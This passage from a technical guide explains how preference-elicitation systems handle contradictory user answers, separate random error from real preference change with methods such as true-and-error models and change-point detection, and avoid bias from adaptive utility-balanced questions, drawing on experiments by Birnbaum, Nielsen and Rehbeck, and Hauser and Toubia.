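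minimize the sum of the yᵢ, subject to u(chosen) − u(rejected) + 100yᵢ ≥ 0.01

Setting yᵢ to 1 adds 100 to the left side, so the constraint no longer excludes anything. For the five statements above, the first solution drops statement 1, and the best of the five policies is then E. The system forbids that solution and runs the program again. The second solution drops statements 2 and 4, after which the weight on speed is above 0.50 and the best policy is A.

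Dropping as few statements as possible is a reasonable default, because under a constant error rate each contradicted answer makes a weight less likely. But the user may be much surer of some statements than of others. In 2006 Mousseau, Luis Dias and José Figueira extended the algorithms to use the user's confidence in each statement. If the user gives statement 1 a confidence of 3, and statements 2 and 4 a confidence of 1 each, dropping statement 1 removes a total confidence of 3, while dropping the other two removes only 2. The system therefore proposes dropping statements 2 and 4 first, and the recommendation changes from E to A.

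The extended algorithms can also weaken a statement instead of deleting it. In sorting problems, for which they were designed, a user's statement that an option belongs in the category "good" might be weakened to "good" or "acceptable". In the driving example, the system could weaken "A over B" to "B is at most half a point better than A". Together with the other four statements, this allows weights from 0.417 to 0.455. E is the best policy throughout that range, as it was after deleting the statement, but the system has kept some of the information. Weakening suits close comparisons. If a user clicked on the wrong policy by mistake, a weaker version of the statement is probably misleading too.

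The remaining way to resolve a contradiction is to use a more flexible model, for example by replacing the weighted sum with curves. Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that a flexible enough model can fit almost any data, including the noise in it. The curves in the earlier table fitted "C over A" and "A over B" perfectly, and would have done so even if "A over B" had been a slip. The 2012 study of linear utility gives a reason to suspect a slip first, because removing two of twenty choices made most people consistent with a weighted sum.

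A new comparison can help to decide whether "A over B" was a slip. The choice between D and B reverses at a weight of 0.50, just like the choice between A and B. If the user picks D, then "A over B" was probably not a slip, and the designer should look for a formula that fits the answers better. If they pick B, the system can drop "A over B" with more confidence. Before adopting a larger model, the designer should check that it predicts held-back answers better than the weighted sum does.

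The system shouldn't raise every contradiction with the user, because slips are common. If every way of resolving a conflict leads to the same recommendation, the system doesn't need to ask about it. In the example, one resolution leads to E and another to A, so the system should ask. It should also check when the user made each statement, because the user may have changed their mind in between, so that the earlier statement was right at the time but only the later one still holds.

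### Objectives missing from the model

A user can also appear to contradict themselves because they care about something the system doesn't record. Suppose the three policies have comfort scores of 7 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C, and the user puts a weight of 0.3 on speed, 0.5 on safety and 0.2 on comfort. The utilities are then 5.6 for A, 5.2 for B and 6.1 for C. The user truthfully says "C over A" and "A over B". In a system that records only speed and safety, these statements contradict each other. With the epsilon program's weight of 0.47, the system recommends B, which this user likes least.

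People often leave out objectives that matter to them. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney (2008) had people list their objectives for a decision and later pick the relevant ones from a longer list. Participants had omitted nearly half of the objectives they later picked, and they considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. Designers who ask users for their objectives only once, at the start, should therefore expect the lists to be incomplete.

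A missing objective causes different contradictions from a mistaken answer. If the model omits comfort but each option has a fixed comfort score, each option's total utility is still a single number. The omission can therefore make the answers imply contradictory weights, but it cannot create a preference cycle. A cycle requires something that varies between questions, such as a photograph of rain that appears on one screen but not another.

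Missing objectives also tend to produce conflicts around the same option, whereas slips affect individual answers. To detect a missing objective, the system can give each option a bonus or penalty and find the smallest one that removes the contradiction. If a user prefers C to A and A to B, the system could raise A by 0.6 points, raise C by 0.5 or lower B by 0.27. The smallest adjustment is to B, which is indeed the uncomfortable policy. Two answers are only weak evidence, but if B needs a penalty for many users, its scores probably leave something out.

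The system can then ask the user whether anything about B bothers them besides its speed and safety. The question takes little effort to answer, and the answer can be more useful than another comparison. If the system only lets the user change their first or second answer, it can't discover a missing objective.

### What people do when they see their own contradictions

Several experiments, most of them on lotteries, have shown people their inconsistent choices and let them revise. In the laboratory experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), 110 subjects first decided which rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow. If they selected a rule, it was applied to make a choice for them that could determine their payment. Subjects selected the six standard rules about 85% of the time, and the reverse of each rule, such as choosing C over A after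 choosing A over B and B over C, about 10% of the time.

The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries, and many of these choices broke rules they had selected. Wanting to follow a rule didn't make them better at following it. For each violation, they saw the rule and their choices side by side, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

The table includes a later online version with 500 participants, which tested only *independence*. Under this rule, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, should not change which of the two a person prefers. The percentages leave out a few people who changed something but remained inconsistent.

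| Rule broken | Violations | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

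When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices, so Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret many of the original choices as mistakes. The evidence for this interpretation is fairly strong for transitivity, where people corrected two thirds of their violations and no one changed their choices to fit the reversed rule. The online results for independence undermine it, because people were just as likely to change their choices to obey the rule as to obey its opposite.

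Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data so that people with many violations didn't count for more than others. They found a reliable difference between a standard rule and its reverse only for transitivity and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that a person who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is gone. The samples for some of the other rules were very small, so they could have missed a real difference. They then retested independence of irrelevant alternatives in a new online experiment with 451 people. The difference replicated, with people correcting on average 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its reverse, but most people didn't change their choices.

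Bayle and colleagues suggest that people recognize violations of simple rules as mistakes but cannot see why they have violated a complicated one. Their data are also consistent with people understanding the independence rule and rejecting it. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave subjects written arguments for and against that rule, and few changed their choices.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same investments in seven formats, for example as a decision tree and as a plain list of final probabilities. When they chose differently in two formats, the researchers showed them both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify this. The students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs. When their choices within a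 format formed a cycle, they could rank the options or tick a box to refuse, and they resolved 72.9% of the cycles.

Two to four weeks after the experiment's first session, 237 students attended a second. Between their first choices and the end of that session, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of possible cases, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. One type of inconsistency didn't decline. In 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, students' choices at a later stage of an investment depended on a safe option they had already turned down. This may be a real preference for some people.

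Of the reasons students gave for revising a choice, 45.7% were that they had made a mistake, and 38.4% were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The second reason is a problem for an elicitation system that treats a revision as a corrected error, because the questions may have altered the preference the system was trying to measure.

### Consistency for its own sake

People may revise contradictory answers because they are embarrassed, or because they think the researcher wants them to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both existing approaches to testing whether axiom violations are mistakes involve some kind of "education" or "preaching". If people revise only to look consistent, their answers will fit a utility function better without being any closer to what they want.

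Benjamin and colleagues tested one version of this worry, that people revise just because someone asks them to reconsider. About half of their prompts showed pairs of choices that were already consistent, and students changed only 1.9% of those, so the request alone rarely led to revision. But the screen for an inconsistent pair pointed out that the student had chosen one way in one question "but" the other way in another, while the screen for a consistent pair had no conflict to point out. The comparison therefore can't separate the wish to correct a mistake from the wish to remove a visible inconsistency.

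A better test is whether revised choices agree more with choices the person makes independently. The students' first choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time, and their final choices 72.2%. Among those who saw the same amounts of money in both sessions, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. If we treat these students' two sessions as repeats of the same query, the formula given earlier implies that their error rate fell from about 0.16 to 0.13. Revision therefore seems to have moved people only slightly towards stable preferences, although their inconsistencies fell by almost two thirds. Much of the improvement within a session may have come from people making their choices consistent with each other without bringing them closer to their stable preferences.

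The number of cycles supports the same conclusion. Students averaged 1.1 cycles at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, but 0.8 at the start of the second. Revising had fixed a particular set of answers without teaching most students to avoid cycles. We would expect this if cycles come from slips, which happen again each time, but also if students had merely complied with the prompt.

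In the online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Participants with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. This may be because people who are less sure of their own judgement are more willing to defer to a rule, though Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation is hard to interpret. Still, a system should not assume that the users who accept its corrections most readily have learned the most.

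These findings give a system that compares policies more reason to question users about a cycle in their choices than about answers that don't fit a weighted sum. Most people want their choices to be transitive, and many will correct a cycle when they see one. Nobody in these experiments endorsed the rule that utility is a weighted sum of speed and safety. Reporting an inconsistency when the user ranks C over A over B holds the user to the designer's formula, so the system should instead report that its model cannot explain the two answers.

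The prompt should show the two or three statements in a minimal contradictory subset, in random order, and make keeping them as easy as changing them. It should also let the user say that two options are about equally good, or that something else matters. There should be few prompts. In a version of the laboratory experiment in which subjects paid $1 to make a choice themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last, probably because they were tired.

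The system should log both the original and the revised answer, but it shouldn't count the revision as an independent observation, because the prompt helped to produce it. Suppose the user changes "A over B" to "B over A" after seeing the conflict with "C over A". If they choose B over D a few questions later without a prompt, that choice is better evidence that their weight on speed is below 0.50 than the revision is.

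## Telling random error from a real change of preference

A user who corrects a contradiction may not know whether their earlier answer was wrong or only out of date. Suppose someone chose A over B at question 3 and B over A at question 12. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that their weight on speed can only be 0.60, which makes A the best policy, or 0.30, which makes C the best. Three explanations need at most one mistake:

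| What happened | Weight that fits the other early answers | Weight that fits later answers | Best policy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip at question 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A |
| Slip at question 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | C |
| Change of mind in between | 0.60 | 0.30 | C |

A few more questions at the end of the session can show whether the user made a mistake on question 12. If they now choose C over A and E over D, and 10% of answers are wrong, those two answers favour a weight of 0.30 by 81 to 1.

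No later question can tell a slip at question 3 from a change of mind, because the current weight is 0.30 and the recommendation is the same in both cases. However, a slip makes only one early answer wrong, while a change of mind makes all the early answers out of date. Only other answers from the start of the session can show which happened, so the designer has to plan to repeat some questions early, before any reversal occurs.

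Counting reversals over the whole session doesn't solve the problem. Let r be the reversal rate that slips alone produce, which is 2e(1 − e) for an error rate of e, and let c be the chance that the user's preference differs between the two askings. Then:

share of repeated pairs that reverse = r + c(1 − 2r)

The reversal rate alone cannot determine both the error rate e and the rate of preference change c. A reversal rate of 18% fits a user who errs 10% of the time and never changes their mind, one who never errs but changes their mind on 18% of pairs, and one who errs 5% of the time and changes their mind on about 10% of pairs.

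### Repeats within a session and between sessions

The *true-and-error model* repeats questions both within a short block and between blocks to separate random error from a change of preference. Its basic idea comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), and Michael Birnbaum has developed it since. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) apply it to individuals in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*. They assume that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block but may change between blocks. If someone answers the same question differently within a block, at least one answer must therefore be an error.

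Each session asks about A and B twice, with other questions in between and the options in swapped positions. Let p be the share of sessions in which the user truly prefers A, and e the chance of an error. The possible pairs of answers then have these probabilities:

P(A, then A) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(A, then B) = P(B, then A) = e(1 − e)

P(B, then B) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

The middle line doesn't contain p, so disagreements within sessions give the error rate. The relative frequency of the two kinds of agreement then gives p.

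The table adapts two cases from Birnbaum (2013), *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*. Both users choose A 60% of the time overall.

| User | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in 63% of sessions, errs 11% of the time | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Always prefers A, errs 40% of the time | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |

A user who changes their mind between sessions rarely gives conflicting answers within one session, while a user who makes many errors contradicts themselves almost half the time, however close together the questions are.

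Critics objected that a model in which preferences may change between sessions could fit any data. Birnbaum replied that the model can fail even with a single question asked twice per session, because it requires the answers "A, then B" to be as common as "B, then A". If 25 sessions in 100 gave the first sequence and 5 the second, a test would easily reject the model. A user who tends to move from A to B during each session would produce this imbalance.

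If a user's preferences change in both directions equally often within sessions, the single-question model would count those changes as errors. Asking several related questions helps tell real changes from errors. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* covers simulations in which preferences changed within sessions, and Birnbaum reports that the tests of fit correctly rejected the model in such cases.

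The true-and-error model also estimates a separate error rate for each pair of options, which takes more data than assuming that errors depend on the utility gap. Birnbaum gives a counterexample to that assumption. Someone who is indifferent between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris will always take Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but adding the dollar leaves their choice between Rome and Paris a toss-up, even though the utility gap is the same in both choices.

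### Thirty sessions in two hours

*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) used the model in an experiment with 24 undergraduates. They chose between gambles with three equally likely prizes, such as X = ($15, $15, $3), Y = ($10, $10, $10) and Z = ($27, $5, $5). The gambles came in four sets of three, giving 12 pairs. Each session contained every pair twice, in opposite positions, plus two questions in which one gamble was clearly better. Each participant completed 30 sessions within two hours, so they chose between each pair 60 times. Three randomly drawn participants received the prize from one of their chosen gambles.

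Birnbaum left out two participants who answered more or less at random. The other 22 contradicted themselves on 13.5% of repeated pairs within sessions and 18.1% between sessions, a statistically significant difference. If we treat these averages as coming from one person, 13.5% implies an error rate of about 7%, and the extra reversals imply that the true preference differed between sessions about 6% of the time. So roughly three quarters of the reversals between sessions would have happened without any change of mind.

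If preferences change gradually, a person's answers should also differ more between sessions that are further apart. To test this, Birnbaum counted the answers that differed between each pair of sessions and correlated the average count with the number of sessions separating them. He then shuffled each person's answers to each question 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce as strong a correlation. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 22 participants, with a median of 0.79, and significant for 15. The answers of four of the other seven fitted a single, unchanging set of preferences.

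One participant's choices changed abruptly. In the first 21 sessions, they chose consistently on 7 to 11 of the 12 repeated pairs. In the last eight, they chose consistently on all 12, choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X in every set. A system that used only the later, more consistent answers would learn a cycle that no utility function fits.

Consistent participants also didn't always choose well. Two who agreed with themselves 99% of the time always picked the clearly worse gamble in the check questions, for example ($8, $8, $8) over ($10, $9, $8). They seem to have followed a rule of taking the gamble with the smaller spread. In this model, a "true" preference is just one that lasts for a session.

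The model's predictions failed for 3 of the 22 participants, including the one who switched to cycles. That is more failures than chance would explain. Participants also chose between similar gambles many times over two hours, so the experiment's 6% is not a forecast for people choosing a car or a reservoir policy. Much larger changes can occur. Birnbaum describes people in earlier experiments with Bahra who reversed their answers to all 20 questions between blocks. With a 10% error rate and no change of preference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 800 trillion.

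### Ten early answers and ten late ones

A designer can also test directly for one change. Suppose a user picks A over B in 8 of 10 early repeats and in 3 of 10 late ones. If nothing changed, the best single estimate is that they choose A 11 times out of 20, so we would expect 5.5 choices of A and 4.5 of B in each half. The likelihood-ratio statistic compares the observed counts with these:

G = 2 × sum of observed × ln(observed / expected)

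= 2 × [8 ln(8/5.5) + 2 ln(2/4.5) + 3 ln(3/5.5) + 7 ln(7/4.5)] ≈ 5.3

If the user's choice rate had stayed the same, G would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 5.3 about 2% of the time. These percentages are approximations that work best with large samples. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements of the 20 answers, gives a probability of 7%, which is weaker evidence of a change.

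The calculation also assumes that the designer chose the split between early and late answers in advance. A designer who instead searches the record for the point where the answers seem to change will often find a large G by chance. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated the thresholds for this case in 1993. If the change could come anywhere in the middle 70% of a long record, G must reach nearly 9 to be significant at the 5% level.

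Even a significant result would show only that the user's answers changed. The user may still prefer A but have become tired and started clicking at random, which would produce three or fewer choices of A in ten 17% of the time. An easy question, such as B against the (5, 5) policy, would reveal random clicking sooner than more repeats of A against B.

Answers can also change because the user has learned to avoid a mistake. As the experiment in *Risky decision making* went on, people less and less often chose gambles that were worse at every level of prize. It seems unlikely that they wanted the worse gambles at the start, so although the change was systematic, their wishes probably stayed the same. The screens around the question may also have changed between the early and late repeats, which raises the separate problem of whether the questions created the preference.

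The example uses 20 repeats of one pair, far more than the three or so that fit into a real session. With three early repeats and three late ones, even a switch from always choosing A to always choosing B gives p = 0.10 in Fisher's test. Four of each are needed for p to fall below 0.05. According to *Individual true and error model* (2020), experiments that fit the model to individuals often need several sessions of an hour or more.

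An error rate from a pilot group makes up for some of the missing data. Suppose the rate is 10%, and a user comparing A and B chooses A twice early in the session and B twice late. The probability that this user changed their mind is 91% if one user in five does so about such a pair during a session, and 68% if one in twenty does. The probability therefore depends on how common changes of mind are, and estimating that requires data from many users.

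The system can also ask about different pairs that test the same weight, instead of repeating a question. A against B, D against E, and D against B all test whether the weight on speed is above 0.50. If the weight has fallen from 0.60 to 0.30, the answers to all three should change, whereas a slip affects only one. This works only if a weighted sum describes the user's preferences.

### Letting the estimate follow the user

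A system can adapt to possible changes without first proving that one happened. The weight on speed is again 0.60 or 0.30, equally likely at the start, and the error rate is 10%. The table compares five rules on the same nine answers, six that fit 0.60 followed by three that fit 0.30. Each entry is the probability that the rule assigns to a weight of 0.30.

| Rule | After six answers for 0.60 | One answer for 0.30 | Two | Three |
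|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.001 |
| Discount old answers by 0.8 per question | <0.001 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Random walk, 5% chance of a switch per question | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Keep only the latest answer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reset after two surprising answers in a row | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The column for one answer shows how badly each rule would react if the user had merely slipped at question 7. Keeping only the latest answer is the worst rule, because a single slip reverses the recommendation. Keeping every answer stops a single slip from changing the recommendation, but the rule needs seven answers for 0.30 before it favours that weight.

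*Discounting* multiplies the weight of each past answer by a fixed factor every time the system asks another question. At a factor of 0.8, all the answers together never carry more weight than five new ones, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on adds up to 5. If a user's preferences never change, discounting therefore loses useful evidence. The newest answer also always counts most, even if it was careless.

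With a *random walk*, the system assumes that the weight itself may move a little between questions. Before each new answer it spreads some probability to other weights, and the answer then concentrates it again. In the table, this means moving 5% of each weight's probability to the other one. Birnbaum's simulation program uses a version for continuous quantities, in which k lies between 0 and 1:

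new value = k × old value + (1 − k) × random draw

If k is 1 the value never changes, and if k is 0 the value is new in every session. Values of k near 1 produce the gradual drift that his correlation test is meant to detect. The designer has to choose how fast the weight can move. If the random walk is too fast, slips get counted as changes of preference, and if it is too slow, the reverse happens.

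*Change-point detection* compares every moment at which a switch could have happened. For the nine answers in the table, suppose there is a 20% prior chance of one switch, equally likely after any of the first eight answers and in either direction. The posterior probability of a switch is then 97%, and the probability that it came right after the sixth answer is 77%. Once the system has located the change, it can give full weight to all the later answers, which still apply. The method works best in hindsight, because a change one answer ago is indistinguishable from a slip.

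*Resetting* discards the old answers once a detector fires. The detector in the table fires only after two surprising answers in a row, so it ignores single slips. But about one in ten users whose preferences haven't changed will slip twice in a row within a dozen questions and lose their earlier answers. A more demanding detector would cause fewer false alarms but react later to real changes.

A designer can choose among these rules by running each one on recorded sessions and seeing which best predicts the next answer. The rule that predicts best for most users may still predict poorly for someone who changes their mind abruptly.

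### Old comparisons in the training of AI systems

Developers who train AI systems on human comparisons face the same problem over months instead of minutes. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that standard training methods treat a change in preferences as noise in the labels. They adapt DPO by multiplying the loss for each comparison by:

γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present, t is when the person made the comparison, and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison 14 steps older than the newest one counts about half as much. The method needs a date for every comparison. It makes an assumption about the total size of the change, but not about its pattern.

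Son and colleagues created the drift themselves. In some datasets they labelled replies with one *reward model*, a program that scores replies, and then switched to another, either suddenly or gradually. In others they used differences of opinion between groups of people. They report that the discounted method did much better than methods that ignore drift, and matched ordinary DPO when preferences did not drift.

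Drift in data pooled from many people may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Son and colleagues list a change in who answers the questions as one possible cause. If a company hires new raters in March, discounting the older comparisons favours the new raters' opinions over the earlier raters'. Asking the same raters some questions again would show whether individuals had changed. Discounting is also of limited help to a model that stays fixed after training, because its users' preferences may continue to change.

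Other work lets the policy respond as preferences change. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* (Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa, 2023) treats the current preferences as part of the program's situation, so the program learns what to do for each combination of circumstances and preferences. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) considers the harder case in which the program cannot see the preferences. Its agent keeps a probability distribution over weights that drift with the context, updates it from recent interactions, and acts on the weights it infers. In the driving example, such an agent could shift towards safety when it starts to rain and back when the rain stops. If the weights depend on the weather, the agent should keep the old answers, because they will apply again on the next dry day.

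### Simulated users who change their minds

Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, compared keeping, discarding and resetting in interactive optimization. Their algorithm keeps 100 candidate options and improves them over many generations by combining and altering them. At each of nine interactions, a simulated user ranks five of the options. The algorithm estimates a utility function from the rankings, infers which objectives the user seems to care about, and uses both to guide the search.

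The test problems had 4, 10 or 20 objectives, of which the simulated user cared about two. At the third interaction, Shavarani and colleagues changed the user's preferences by pairing an objective the user cared about with one they didn't, and mixing the two scores:

new score = (1 − γ) × own score + γ × partner's score

This γ measures the size of the change, unlike the discount factor in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. At 0 nothing changes. At 0.5, a user who had cared about speed but not comfort would give the two equal weight, and at 1 they would care about comfort but not speed. The experiment used values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran each configuration 40 times. The algorithm had no advance information about when the change would come or how large it would be.

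Shavarani and colleagues tried three rules for old rankings: keep them all, keep only the latest, or discard the old ones when the algorithm detects a change. Keeping only the latest ranking gave the worst final options however large the change in preference was, which is unsurprising when one ranking covers five options and there may be 20 objectives.

The other two rules, keeping everything and resetting on detection, were closer. With no change, they differed considerably during the session, apparently in favour of keeping everything. The gap narrowed as the change grew and had mostly disappeared at 0.5. At 0.75, resetting did better in the early interactions. By the end, resetting gave better options at every size of change, most clearly for severe changes. Shavarani and colleagues describe these results mainly in words and graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

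The two rules differ even when the user's preferences don't change. If the detector never fires, resetting on detection is the same as keeping everything, so this difference can arise only if the detector fires while preferences are constant. That could happen, for example, when the algorithm discovers an objective that the user cared about all along, because the detector fires whenever the newest ranking suggests an objective that the algorithm isn't currently optimizing.

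It may also fire by chance, because a ranking of five options is little evidence about which of 20 objectives someone cares about. If the objectives are unrelated and 18 of them don't matter to the user, the probability that at least one of those 18 ranks the five options in exactly the user's order, or exactly the reverse, is 26%.

The detector also misses many real changes. It responds only to objectives outside the current set, so it does not fire when the weights of objectives already in the set change. For example, a user whose weight on speed falls from 0.60 to 0.30 now wants C instead of A, but the detector does not fire because the algorithm was already optimizing speed and safety. Nor does it fire if the user stops caring about an objective, because the remaining ones are still in the set. When the algorithm is optimizing every objective, as one version does at the start, the detector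 cannot fire. When it does fire, it discards every earlier ranking, including those that still apply. Shavarani and colleagues suggest keeping the old rankings that agree with the new preferences.

The effects of a change also varied between problems. Averaged over all the rules and sizes of change, utility on one problem fell from 0.977 at the third interaction to 0.878 at the fourth, and recovered only to 0.907 by the ninth. When the algorithm could drop objectives that seemed irrelevant, utility ended at 0.948. On another group of problems, average utility rose from 0.729 to 0.780 between the same two interactions.

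Above all, the experiment didn't test whether the algorithm can tell a change of preference from an error. The simulated users ranked options by their utility functions, and the published design includes no errors in their rankings. The researchers added noise in some runs, but only to the scores of objectives that had become identical across all the options, so that the algorithm wouldn't treat those objectives as irrelevant.

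In an earlier experiment, Campigotto and Passerini (2010), in *Adapting to a Realistic Decision Maker*, measured how much inaccurate and contradictory answers reduce the quality of the results from an algorithm of the same family. According to Shavarani and colleagues, Campigotto handles drift in this algorithm by discounting old answers and keeping the candidate options diverse.

The search needs to keep a diverse set of options, because even a correct estimate of the new preferences is not enough if the search has already abandoned the region the user now wants. In a 2018 paper, Kendall Taylor and Xiaodong Li studied how quickly algorithms respond to changed preferences. Their 2019 follow-up with Chan, *Improving Algorithm Response to Preference Changes in Multiobjective Optimisation Using Archives*, keeps an archive of options found earlier. When the preferences change, the algorithm brings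 back archived options close to the new region. An archive adds little overhead, and it is also useful after slips because the system doesn't need to know why the user changed direction.

Simulated users are popular partly because real ones are difficult to study. *A virtual-decision-maker library considering personalities and dynamically changing preference structures* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2017) mentions people's subjectivity and fatigue as reasons experiments with them are hard to design. With a simulated user, the researcher knows the true preferences and when they changed, and so can measure exactly how quickly a method adapts.

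However, the researcher running a simulation also decides how large the change is, when it comes and whether it is sudden. Shavarani and colleagues' simulated users change at the third interaction whatever options they have seen, whereas real people are more likely to change because of what they have seen. A simulation can show which rule works best if a quarter of users change their minds abruptly, but not whether a quarter of users do. To find that out, a designer would have to repeat questions in real sessions, some after a short gap and some after a long one, with enough people to estimate how common each kind of reversal is.

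## Adaptive questions and statistical bias

A system can seem to detect a change in preference when the user's preferences have not changed. If it picks each question based on earlier answers, an error in one answer affects what it asks next, and its estimates can shift steadily in one direction during the session.

### Asking about the closest pair

Many adaptive systems ask the user to compare the two options that the current estimate rates as most nearly equal, a method market researchers call *utility balance*. If the estimate already implies that the user strongly prefers A, the answer "A" adds little. The answer to a close comparison is hard to predict, so it seems more informative.

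The drawback of adaptive questions is that people answer close comparisons least reliably, as most of the response models predict. As the estimate improves, nearly tied pairs become easier to find, so the questions get harder during the session.

In a survey about laptop bags, Hauser and Toubia (2005) found that response errors were 16% larger on utility-balanced questions than on a fixed set (*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*), though some marketing researchers have argued that hard questions are worth asking because people think longer about them and make fewer errors.

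Their paper is about *conjoint analysis*, in which researchers estimate the value of each product feature from people's judgements of whole products. One of the most popular versions, adaptive conjoint analysis, has used utility balance since the late 1970s. It first asks respondents to rate the features directly. It then shows them pairs of products and asks how much better one is than the other, so each answer is a number and not just a choice.

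Balance also wastes information when the answers are numerical. If every pair is nearly tied, the answers show how the features compare with one another but not how much any of them is worth. In simulations, balanced questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed design. Balance can help with plain choices, because a choice the model can already predict carries little information.

### How one error picks the next question

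Hauser and Toubia explain the bias using a bag with two optional features, a handle and a pocket. Suppose the handle is worth 30 points to a respondent and the pocket 20. The most balanced first question compares a bag with only the handle to a bag with only the pocket. The true answer is 10 points in favour of the handle, but the respondent's answer contains an error.

The second question measures one feature on its own. Utility balance picks the feature that seems worth less, because adding it changes the value less. The system then calculates the other feature's value by adding the difference between the two features from the first answer. Suppose the first answer has an error of −20, 0 or +20, each equally likely, and the second answer is exact.

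| Error in first answer | Handle's apparent lead | Second question is about | Estimate for the handle (true value 30) | Estimate for the pocket (true value 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | handle | 30 | 40 |
| 0 | 10 | pocket | 30 | 20 |
| +20 | 30 | pocket | 50 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | | 36.7 | 26.7 |

Both estimates are 6.7 points too high on average, although the errors average zero. If the second question were always about the pocket, the three estimates for the handle would be 10, 30 and 50, which average to the correct value. Utility balance prevents this cancellation because it adds the apparent lead to the value of whichever feature seems to be ahead and never subtracts one from any feature.

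The bias is the same number of points for both features, so it is proportionally larger for the less valuable one, at 33% against 22%. Hauser and Toubia prove that this holds for any error that averages zero, as long as the error is sometimes large enough to reverse the apparent order. (The last sentence of the proof in the *Technical Appendix* names the larger value instead, but the algebra above it agrees with the paper.)

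Adaptive questions can bias estimates through a *winner's curse*, an effect named after a result about auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same oil field, the winner is usually someone who overestimated it. A system that searches hundreds of possible pairs for the smallest predicted difference will often pick a pair that looks close only because of earlier errors. The answer then tends to show a larger difference than predicted, and the estimates rise to fit it.

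### The size of the bias

In the main simulation, 1,000 identical respondents valued ten features at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 points. Each answered 20 balanced questions, with errors that had a standard deviation of 20 points. The average estimate was 11.8 for the feature worth 10 and 111.6 for the feature worth 100.

Dividing all the estimates by a common factor doesn't fix this, because the small values are 18% too high and the large ones about 11% too high. The difference matters when a company converts points to money. In the simulation, a price cut of $30 was worth 20 points, so the 100-point feature was worth $150. With the price cut estimated at 23.6 points, the feature came out at $142. A company that could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

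Hauser and Toubia then varied a similar simulation, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 100, to isolate the cause.

| Version of the simulation | Average bias in points |
|---|---|
| Questions chosen for utility balance | 4.21 |
| Same procedure without utility balance | 0.11 |
| Only pairs with equally many features on each side | −0.25 |
| Balanced questions kept, but with newly drawn errors in the answers | 0.20 |

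Only the first figure differs significantly from zero. The last row used the same questions as the first, but they no longer depended on the errors in the answers, and the bias disappeared. Pairs with the same number of features on each side also remove the bias, because a surprising answer then raises some estimates about as much as it lowers others.

The bias also grew over roughly the first 20 questions, then levelled off. Hauser and Toubia warn that an analyst could mistake this rise for a change in what respondents want. A designer who sees a trend in a user's estimated weights during an adaptive session should therefore repeat some early questions before treating it as preference drift.

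The evidence from real respondents is weaker. In the laptop bag survey, the researchers randomly assigned 88 people to fixed questions and 80 to adaptive ones. The estimated values were 42% larger on average in the adaptive group, but almost all of the increase came from three of the ten features (the handle, the colour and the size), and the estimates for three others fell. The theory predicts a larger proportional gap for less valuable features, but the gap was not significantly larger for them. The groups were also different people, and some respondents may use more of the answer scale when two products are close, which would raise the estimates without any winner's curse. The survey therefore shows that the method of choosing questions can change the estimates a lot, but not how much of the difference comes from the winner's curse.

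A second bias appears when a company pools answers from people with different tastes. Suppose people's values for the handle and the pocket are independent and spread evenly between 20 and 80 points, and nobody makes errors. The system asks about the handle on its own only when the respondent values it less than the pocket. These people value the handle at 40 points on average, compared with 50 for everyone. In a simulation with ten features, this *selection bias* pulled the pooled estimates down by 41%. Methods that adjust each person's estimate towards the group average don't solve the problem, because that average is also too low.

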